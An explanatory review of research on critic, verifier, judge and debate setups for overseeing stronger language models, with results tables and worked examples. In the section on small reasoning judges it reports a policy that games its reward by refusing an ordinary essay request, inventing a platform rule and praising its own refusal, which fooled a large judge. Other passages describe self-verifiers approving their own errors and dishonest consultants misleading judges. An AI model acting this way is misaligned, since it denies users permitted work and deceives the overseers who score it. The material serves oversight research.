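The two-stage method also helped a 3-billion-parameter critic outperform every 7-billion-parameter critic trained in another way, with correct verdicts on 82.8% of answers. But each critic reviewed a policy of its own size, and the smaller policy's errors may have been easier to spot.

The benefit was much smaller when a 7-billion-parameter critic reviewed a 72-billion-parameter policy. On a subset of MATH, the policy's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3%. On TheoremQA, a harder set of university-level questions, it rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Only 46.6% of the critic's verdicts on TheoremQA were correct, whereas calling every answer wrong would have been correct 78.6% of the time. The critic must have misjudged at least two-fifths of the policy's wrong answers.

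In all these tests, a model read the critiques. Human raters usually need the verdict and the reason for it more than advice on revision, so training a critic only through revised answers would neglect what they need most.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared training with size more directly. Their critics watched larger coding agents try to fix real software problems and gave general guidance every few steps. Without a critic, GPT-OSS-120B fixed 20.4% of the problems. An untrained critic with 4 billion parameters lowered this to 16.8%, but the same critic raised it to 34.8% after two stages of training. A critic twice the size that had received only the first stage raised it to 31.4%. The smaller critic with more training did better than the larger one with four of six agents and worse with the other two.

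Some of what the critics learned was basic. Before training, a critic with 8 billion parameters followed the required format in only 43.4% of its responses, compared with 85.8% afterward. When the untrained critic reported an error, it nearly always told the agent to run a test. The trained critics didn't need a larger model during use, but training them depended on a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the example critiques and later chose between the small critic's attempts. Opus was still far better as a critic. One agent, Qwen3-32B, fixed 26.8% of problems with guidance from Opus, compared with 14.4% with the best small critic.

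### Reading the same answer many times

Extra computation can also take the form of repeated attempts. Suppose a critic has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it reads an answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight finds it is:

*1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup> = 83%*

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a critic has a 5% chance of inventing a serious flaw each time it reads a sound answer, it has a 34% chance of inventing at least one over eight readings. Someone or something then has to sort the real flaws from the invented ones.

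*DeepSeekMath-V2* automates this sorting for mathematical proofs. A verifier reads each proof several times, and further checks test whether each flaw it reports is real. A proof keeps a low score only if enough of the readings report flaws that most of the checks confirm. If no reading finds a genuine flaw, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

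Training the verifier with these second checks also raised the average quality of its explanations from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing how accurately it scored proofs. But the quality scores came from the model that did the checking, so they are not independent evidence.

The same project found that using one model to both write and check proofs is not enough. When the developers asked the proof writer to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They had to reward it specifically for admitting errors.

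The calculation for repeated readings assumes independent attempts, but a critic that doesn't understand a flaw may miss it every time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that consulting more AI judges can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer if they share blind spots. It recommends measuring a check's error rate again whenever the policy changes, because stronger policies' errors are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues also found. Extra computation therefore helps most with flaws the critic can already find some of the time.

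### A small judge that reasons

More reasoning can also appear to make up for a judge's small size when the judge is used to train another model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Some small judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the large judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies on the small judges' scores and evaluated those policies with gpt-oss-120b.

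Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually got high scores from that judge while its scores from the large judge fell. Using a larger judge for training only delayed this, even at 14 billion parameters. By contrast, a policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters kept improving according to the large judge. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, this policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

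Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted this. On a fixed set of answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the large judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

But the policy had not learned to write better answers. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, it refused, claiming that a platform rule prohibited writing essays. It added a line to make its response look finished, praised its own refusal, and then invented a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. The large judge gave this response the top score of 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

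The large judge's scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policy had learned the trick. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against this specific pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

Training against the small reasoning judge thus produced a policy that was better at deceiving stronger judges, so the small judge should not count as a successful substitute for a larger one. One possible reason the deception worked is that the small judge picked up the large judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the large judge's written reasoning, the resulting policies fooled only the judges that had trained them. Longer reasoning also brought a judge's scores closer to the large judge's, but this has limited value when the large judge can be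 fooled.

These judges gave only scores, and no person read the responses during training. A human rater would have noticed immediately that the essay was missing. Subtler tricks might still get past a rater, especially if they also fooled the critic.

Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion offer better protection. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a code critic against the results of running the code. Its method left fewer errors of each of the seven types examined, and its developers saw no sign of the policy gaming the reward. They think this may be because the critic's training was tied to test results. But the method needs a runnable test for every training task, and raters most need a critic on tasks that have no such test.

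## Critics weaker or stronger than the policy

A critic may be able to help a policy with a question the critic couldn't answer itself. It might only point out that a solution skips a case or ignores a condition, and the policy can then work out the correction itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tested this idea with critics much smaller than the policies they reviewed.

### A weak critic and a strong reader

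As in *Critique-RL*, the policy answers a question, reads the critic's feedback and then revises its answer. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion) on the GPQA Diamond science questions and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems. The policies had up to 16 tries at each question, and a question counted as solved if any of the final answers was right.

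| Test | One try, policy alone | One try, with critique | 16 tries, policy alone | 16 tries, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The AIME critic solved only 40.0% of the problems in one try, but the policy's score still rose when it was given that critic's critiques. The only large gain is on IFEval; the AIME gain is two problems out of 60, and the one-try gain on GPQA is also small.

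The results for 16 tries are harder to interpret, because the scoring assumes that someone with 16 answers can tell which one is right. The policy also uses more computation when it has a critic, since it writes two answers per try. A rough correction is to compare eight tries with critiques to 16 without, so that the policy writes 16 answers either way. Scores are still higher with critiques on GPQA (86.4% against 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but slightly lower on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

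A bigger problem is that the researchers never had the policy revise its answers without a critique, so some of the gain may come from revision alone. The IFEval results give some reason to suspect this. In one test, the researchers reused a single critique for all of a question's answers, choosing, where possible, one that had turned a right answer wrong. With 16 tries, the policy then scored 83.3% on GPQA, slightly lower than without critiques, but 88.0% on IFEval, still ten points higher than without them.

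The researchers also used weak critiques to train the policy. In each round, the policy answers every question eight times, the critic reviews each answer, and the policy revises it. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. The policy then learns to make the same word-by-word predictions without the critique as with it. The next round uses new answers because the policy's mistakes change as it learns.

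Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% with this training. Progress was less steady on science questions, where a 1.7-billion-parameter critic helped train a 4-billion-parameter policy. The average rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but had fallen to 39.3% after ten. The test had only 121 questions, and the researchers highlight the best round, which they could identify only from its test score.

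This training method requires the right answers to choose which critiques to keep, so it doesn't suit tasks without an answer key. The reported results also compare the trained policy only with its starting point, so we can't tell how much it would have gained from the answer key without a critic.

No human rater took part in these experiments. A policy that knows how to check a boundary case can use a hint to do so, but a rater who doesn't know how needs the critic to identify the case and explain what goes wrong.

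### Revising with and without a critique

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used separate models to write, criticise and revise, and varied the size of one model at a time. Their Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, making programs faster and supplying a missing sentence in a story.

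In one set of tests, the largest model wrote the first answer and the smallest criticised it. Models of every size then revised the answer with or without the critique. Averaged over the revisers, results were 4 to 11 points better with the critique than without it, depending on the task, so even a very weak critic helped.

The critic's size mattered much less than the reviser's. On the programming task, the best and worst results differed by 4 points across critics and by 50 points across revisers. Critic size still made some difference, with results varying by 9 points on meeting planning and 8 on news summaries.

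Yang and colleagues scored samples of the critiques by hand to find out why. On logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques were not misleading, compared with 70% for the largest. The larger critic's main advantage was finding more errors. One meeting plan gave Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and scheduled Nancy before she was available. The smaller critic reported only the first mistake, while the larger one reported both.

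Both mistakes are easy to check because the question states the required times. The researchers also limited the puzzles and meeting plans to easier examples. A small critic would probably do worse if recognising a flaw required knowledge it lacked.

Critic size mattered more in *Prompt Codebooks* (2026), where replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered overall performance by 9.5 points. The paper's method uses the critic's feedback to improve the instructions given to a model, so the result may not carry over to reviewing answers.

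A weak reviser can also make an answer worse when the advice is good. Yang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and reviser size with their largest writer and critic. In 12 of them, the revised answers were worse on average than the first answers. They then examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had spoiled an answer. In 41, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply the critique. In the other nine, the reviser followed misleading advice that the largest reviser had ignored.

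A weak critic is therefore less risky when its reader can tell good advice from bad. The 32-billion-parameter reviser could often do this because it was as capable as the model that wrote the answer. A human rater may know less than the policy and so find a misleading critique harder to dismiss.

### Errors that weaker checkers miss

A critic can only prompt a correction if it notices an error, and stronger policies make errors that are harder to notice. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used the same checker, GPT-4o-mini, to judge school mathematics answers from Qwen2.5 policies of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a policy with half a billion parameters, but 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Results for the three largest policies, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to tell apart.

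Subtler mistakes may not explain all of this increase. A strong policy's few wrong answers tend to be on harder questions, and some may be correct answers that the answer key marks as errors. But Zhou and colleagues also found a large effect in a comparison that accounted for question difficulty.

Rajput and colleagues also kept the policy fixed and changed the checker. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers, while two stronger checkers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, accepted only 5–9%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct answers. It rejected 46% of all the answers, when only 39% were wrong. If it caught 95% of the wrong answers, they made up about 37 of those 46 percentage points and correct answers made up the other 9, so it rejected roughly one correct answer in seven.

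A weak critic's verdicts do not show how many errors it misses. Rajput and colleagues built a system in which a stronger model replaced any answer that GPT-4o-mini rejected, and then repeatedly trained the policy on the replacements. Judging by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, about 3% of the final answers were wrong throughout training. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%, and the training was making the policy worse. This was a single training run, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Measuring how many errors a weak critic misses requires an independent source of correct answers, at least for a sample.

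*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares seven models on how well their justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. On all five test sets, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, mainly because of how they justified wrong answers. A critic or rater reviewing a strong policy may therefore face subtler errors and more convincing justifications for them.

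### When a stronger checker adds little

In mathematics, GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering strong policies' answers. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage also shrank on easy questions, where both checkers recognised most correct answers, and on the hardest questions, where neither was good enough to help much.

In these cases, filtering by either checker added little, so a developer who chose the smaller one to save money would still have poor oversight of the strong policy.

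Filtering helped most when the policy was weak enough to make obvious errors but strong enough to produce some right answers. On a set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

Question difficulty and policy strength affected verification differently. As questions got harder, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently. A rater who uses a critic on hard questions should therefore expect more false alarms, and more missed errors as well if the policy is strong.

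### Advice the policy cannot follow

A stronger critic may identify more improvements than the policy can make. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied this with writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They gave the same first draft to critics of different sizes and had the same policy revise it each time.

In one case, the policy, Qwen3-8B, was asked to revise a martial-arts story centered on calligraphy. A critic of the same size suggested adding a former rival, connecting calligraphy to freedom and showing how the hero's journey affected other people. The policy largely followed these suggestions. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested making the story's symbols, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue work together. The policy added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but it didn't connect the rival to the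 climax.

A judge model rated the larger critic's advice 9.00 out of 10 and the smaller critic's 8.33. But it gave the policy only 3.50 for following the larger critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

The researchers picked this case because it showed such a mismatch, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better. The average effect over 1,000 writing tasks was much smaller. For the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the larger critic's advice scored 0.13 points higher than the smaller critic's, but the policy scored 0.22 points lower at following it. The larger critic's advice still improved the writing by 0.09 points more.

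In all five comparisons, the larger critic led to better revisions than the smaller one, but by less than 0.15 points. Giving the same critique to a larger reviser added between 0.31 and 0.56 points. As in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reader's ability mattered more than the critic's.

Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for this policy, rewarding it for pointing out a real weakness that the policy then fixed. They compared it with an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic and several controls on a writing test where the policy's first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100.

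| What the policy received before revising | Improvement, in points |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| General advice, the same for every draft | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique from the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 1.49 |
| A critique from the trained 8-billion-parameter critic | 2.78 |

The large critic added only about half a point to what the policy achieved by revising on its own. The trained critic added 1.8 points. That benefit disappeared when its critiques were paired with the wrong drafts, so the policy was evidently using the feedback specific to each draft.

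A model scored this test, so Kim and colleagues also asked people to judge. They trained a separate copy of the policy for each critic, using revisions made with that critic's help, and raters compared the copies' writing on 50 tasks. On 35 tasks, raters preferred the copy trained with help from the small trained critic, and on seven they preferred the copy trained with help from the large critic.

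A critic trained for one reader is not necessarily the best for another. The policy's score rose 3.63 points after it learned from revisions made with a critic tailored to it, but only 2.29 points when the critic was tailored to a smaller Llama model. A critic meant for human raters may likewise need training on whether people understand its critiques and use them correctly.

### A stronger critic for coding agents

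Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, tested critics on multi-step programming tasks. The critic reviews the agent's work at intervals, and when the agent repeats itself, runs into errors or says it has finished. It can let the agent continue or raise one issue, with evidence, a suggested correction and a way to tell when the issue is solved. A separate call to the same model checks the critique before the agent sees it. The critic then tracks the issue until there is evidence that the agent has solved it.

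In one task, an agent searched the code eight times with an option its search tool did not support. It had hidden the tool's error messages, so it saw only empty results. The critic noticed the pattern and suggested a search that worked. The agent completed the task, which it had failed in all three attempts without a critic.

In the main tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed four open-weight policies. With the critic, the success rate of the smallest policy, Qwen3.5-9B, rose by 12.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, a harder set of programming tasks, it solved none with or without the critic.

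Qwen3.8-27B solved 32.4% of the DeepSWE tasks alone and 41.3% with the critic. On SWE-Bench Pro, where it already solved 75.3% alone, the critic added only 4.0 points, about as much as results vary between runs. For a critic to help, the policy must be making mistakes that it can correct once they are pointed out.

Mei and colleagues also tested each policy as its own critic. On DeepSWE, self-critique raised the success rates of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each, at least as much as critiques from Claude did. For Qwen3.5-9B, self-critique added at most 2.7 points on the other two test sets, while critiques from GPT-5.6 Sol added at least 12.4.

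Self-critique may have helped the stronger policies because they could already fix many of their mistakes, such as the bad search, once a critique pointed them out. But self-critique uses extra computation, and the researchers did not give the same amount to an agent without a critic.

Qwen3.5-9B also worked on tasks with the stronger Qwen3.8-27B as its critic, then trained on its own successful attempts. After this training, its success rate without a critic on unfamiliar SWE-Bench Pro projects rose from 28.7% to 38.9%. Training it on the larger model's successful attempts instead raised that rate to 39.5%, but lowered its success rate on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%. Training on its own critic-assisted attempts raised the Terminal-Bench rate to 25.8%. The stronger model was more useful as a critic than as an example to copy, although both methods relied on tests to identify successful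 attempts.

### Correct work spoiled by criticism

A critic can rescue work that was going to fail, but it can also disrupt work that was going to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put both effects into one calculation:

*change in success rate = (share that would fail × share of those rescued) − (share that would succeed × share of those spoiled)*

In their pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the tasks by itself. The critic's interventions turned about 12% of those failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. The expected gain is therefore 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The 56% figure is a rough estimate because Qwen3-8B had so few successes. The largest statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

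If a stronger policy failed only 30% of the tasks and the rescue and spoiling rates stayed the same, the critic would lower the success rate by about 36 points. A critic that helps a weak policy can therefore harm a strong one without becoming less accurate, because the strong policy has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil.

Vasudev and colleagues used a critic that had only 0.6 billion parameters but predicted failure well. Given one failing and one successful example, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Even so, its interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on a question-answering test from 64% to below 39%. Critics with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better, probably because there was too little varied training data.

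These critics could only undo the agent's last step or warn it that it was likely to fail. They never explained what was wrong. A specific critique might do less damage, since the agent can check it against the work.

Written critiques can also spoil correct work. In the *Opera* experiments, stronger policies given critiques solved more of the tasks they had never solved alone than weaker policies did, but failed more of the tasks they had always solved alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger policies act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is needed. Overall, the critic still helped all four policies.

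When critiques were delivered without being checked first, Qwen3.8-27B's gain fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE. This test also removed the check that an issue was solved before the critic dropped it, so bad critiques may not explain the whole loss. Still, even a critic as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from rechecking its own objections.

### Reviewing the most capable model

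Without a stronger critic, the developer of the most capable model can have it review its own work, or use a weaker model.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them, and all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After allowing for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

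Lu and colleagues found that this problem grows with ability. The more accurate a model was at answering questions, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and its own family, though it became slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The most capable model may therefore review other models' answers very well and still miss errors in its own.

This is a reason to consider a somewhat weaker critic from another developer, which may catch a misconception that the strongest model would accept. However, Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlap considerably even between different companies' best models. The critic will also face subtle errors of the kind that weaker checkers often miss.

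Self-critique may still help with slips that the model can recognise when it looks again, as with the stronger policies in *Opera*. A smaller critic may also be enough for these. When the 32-billion-parameter model in the experiments by Yang and colleagues wrote and revised the answers, replacing a tiny critic with one as large as the model made a fairly modest difference. But the tiny critic could check much of that work against the question. If finding the flaw takes knowledge that only the strongest model has, a weaker critic is unlikely to report it, and the strongest model may have made the error because its own knowledge is wrong.

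## Weak judges assisted by strong critics

A judge may be weaker than both the policy and the critic, as a person would be when judging a superhuman model with help from a critic as capable as the model. The critic could find flaws that the judge would never have found alone, but the judge would still have to decide which of the reported flaws were real.

Suppose a critic reviews 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones. It reports the real flaw in 80 of the flawed answers and invents a flaw in 20 of the sound ones. Three judges who find no flaws themselves would use the same critic with different results:

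| Judge | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers wrongly rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every objection | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Accepts half of the objections at random | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Accepts 90% of valid objections and 20% of false ones | 72 | 4 | 32 |

A weak judge who accepts everything the critic says makes exactly as many mistakes as the critic, so trust alone can raise the judge only to the critic's level. To do better, the judge must be able to tell valid objections from false ones. Trust also offers no protection if the critic is less accurate than the judge believes or has learned to mislead.

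### Judges who could not read the text

The early experiments with weak judges tested *debate*, in which two experts argue for opposite answers, so each is in effect a critic of the other's answer. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In these experiments the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right only half the time.

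In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as experts and judges. The experts read a science fiction story and argued over which of two answers to a question about it was correct. The judge could not read the story, only the experts' arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

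*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection. Language models were the experts, and both models and people were judges. The strongest expert, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive.

| Experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
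| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In the first study, replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human experts raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and the mix of participants varied over the months of the experiment. Accuracy in consultancy probably fell because human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

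Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more thoroughly. They made 20 debaters of varying strength from four models, mostly by changing how many arguments each debater could choose from. They rated each debater by how often it persuaded a judge, regardless of whether its answer was correct. When debaters argued against copies of themselves, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. With a lone consultant, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. The debate result held more roughly with human judges, who were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

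A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question, and a judge who has not read the story can't know it exists. This happened in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, and in 74% of those that human judges got wrong in the second study. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

The certified quotations were essential to this. Khan and colleagues' model judge did best when it saw only the quotations, worse when it saw both quotations and arguments, and worst when it saw only the arguments. Judges therefore benefited mainly from evidence they could rely on without trusting either debater, while the arguments helped the dishonest side.

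These experts' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions before a weaker model, Claude 2, which had access to the same information as the debaters. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than on its own. The researchers suspected that it was too weak to weigh the arguments.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined whether debate helps when judges lack skill instead of information. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, always with one right and one wrong answer:

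- **Hidden text (three tasks).** Only the debaters could read the source. Two tasks used stories and Wikipedia articles. The third used hard science questions from GPQA, with an expert's explanation as the hidden source.
- **Nothing hidden (five tasks).** These covered college subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the GPQA questions without the explanation.
- **Images (one task).** Judge and debaters saw the same college-level questions with pictures. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge these.

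Debate gave judges higher accuracy than consultancy in all three groups. This is a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who simply answers the question without help is a harder comparison, and there the results depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against no help, text hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden |
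|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most relevant judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. One result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. Debate made no clear difference on the image questions either. On the questions where text was hidden from the judge, every judge did even better when it could read the source than it did with debate, so debate recovered only part of what the judge was missing.

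Stronger debaters also helped judges less than in the earlier work. Judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' persuasiveness on tasks where text was hidden from the judges, but hardly changed on the other tasks.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. The debater defending the right answer had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on this criticism. A better critic would not have prevented these errors, since the judge already had the critique it needed. In six of the other twelve debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited this.

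The researchers also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it believed, which is closer to how a developer would use it. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. A lone consultant convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent helped judges catch wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about as accurate with an opponent as without one, and the weaker judges were less accurate. A developer might still prefer debate for training, where accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

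### A critic that is free to agree

In most of these debates, a debater had to defend the wrong answer. A critic that helps raters has no assigned side and can say that an answer is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such a critic without hiding anything from the judge.

The policy solves a problem. The critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The policy and the critic then make two speeches each, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition there is no critic, and the policy defends its own solution.

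The code tasks were 976 competition problems with hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each score combines precision and recall, so a judge who approves everything gets zero for recognising incorrect solutions.

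| Policy and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by policy | Solved alone by judge | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
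| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the two small changes are not. In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions that the policy had defended. Wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrong rejections changed by less than 3.

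A judge could benefit from a critic even if it was bad at the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but it gained as much as a judge that solved most of its problems. Checking a proposed rule against the example grids is evidently much easier than discovering the rule.

More text arguing for the solution did not have the same effect. On the code tasks, Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. This did not significantly change the larger Qwen judge's score, and it lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

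### The critic's advantage over the judge

All the models in these pairings were better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them. They produced correct solutions 60–74% of the time and, as critics, gave the right verdict on 76–91% of solutions. The two failed pairings also had this gap, so it does not explain why debate helped in only some cases.

A better explanation is the critic's *classification advantage*, which is how much more accurately the critic tells correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge does when it sees the solution alone. The share of wrong verdicts shows this most simply:

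| Judge | Judge sees solution only | Judge also sees first critique | Judge sees full debate | Critic's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 23% | 22% | 24% |

In the first three pairings, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the unaided judge, and with its help the judge's error rate fell to about the critic's. In the last two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge or slightly worse, so the judge had little to gain from it. The gpt-oss critic was much larger than its judge and solved more problems, but it was no better at recognising wrong solutions.

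Elasky and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, judge the same debates in place of Qwen3.5-35B. The benefit of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the larger judge needed less help from the critic. It scored 81 out of 100 without a critic, compared with 69 for the smaller judge, while both scored about 83 or 84 with one.

Part of the original 14-point benefit came from instructing the judge to distrust the policy's defence and work through an example itself. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge did better without a critic than it had before, and the benefit of debate fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate for that pairing. They did not repeat the logic experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains may also be too high.

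The classification advantage also explains the earlier results. A debater who has read a story almost certainly knows the right answer better than a judge who has not. When both can see everything, a stronger debater may have little or no advantage. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three in which debate worked were also the most capable, so some other benefit of capability could be responsible.

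### Checking a critique or taking it on trust

One of the code problems asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The policy's program rejected *s* only if it was below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one node.

Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again and tested the program on a new case, *n* = *s* = 3. The minimum sum for three nodes is 5, so the program should have rejected this input but did not. The critic had narrowed the review of a long program to one claim that even a much weaker judge could test.

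In another problem, the program printed 4 when the input was zero, but the right answer was 1. The gpt-oss critic identified the case and the right answer, though it wrongly predicted that the program would print 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. It then dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99% confidence. Working through the program's three lines by hand would have revealed both the judge's mistake and the critic's.

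Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and mark whether the judge had done any checking itself. They counted only correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges had checked in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% of the time when it saw only a solution, but 16% when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 61% to 25%. The researchers have not compared Claude's markings with a person's, but the drops are too large to be due to small marking errors.

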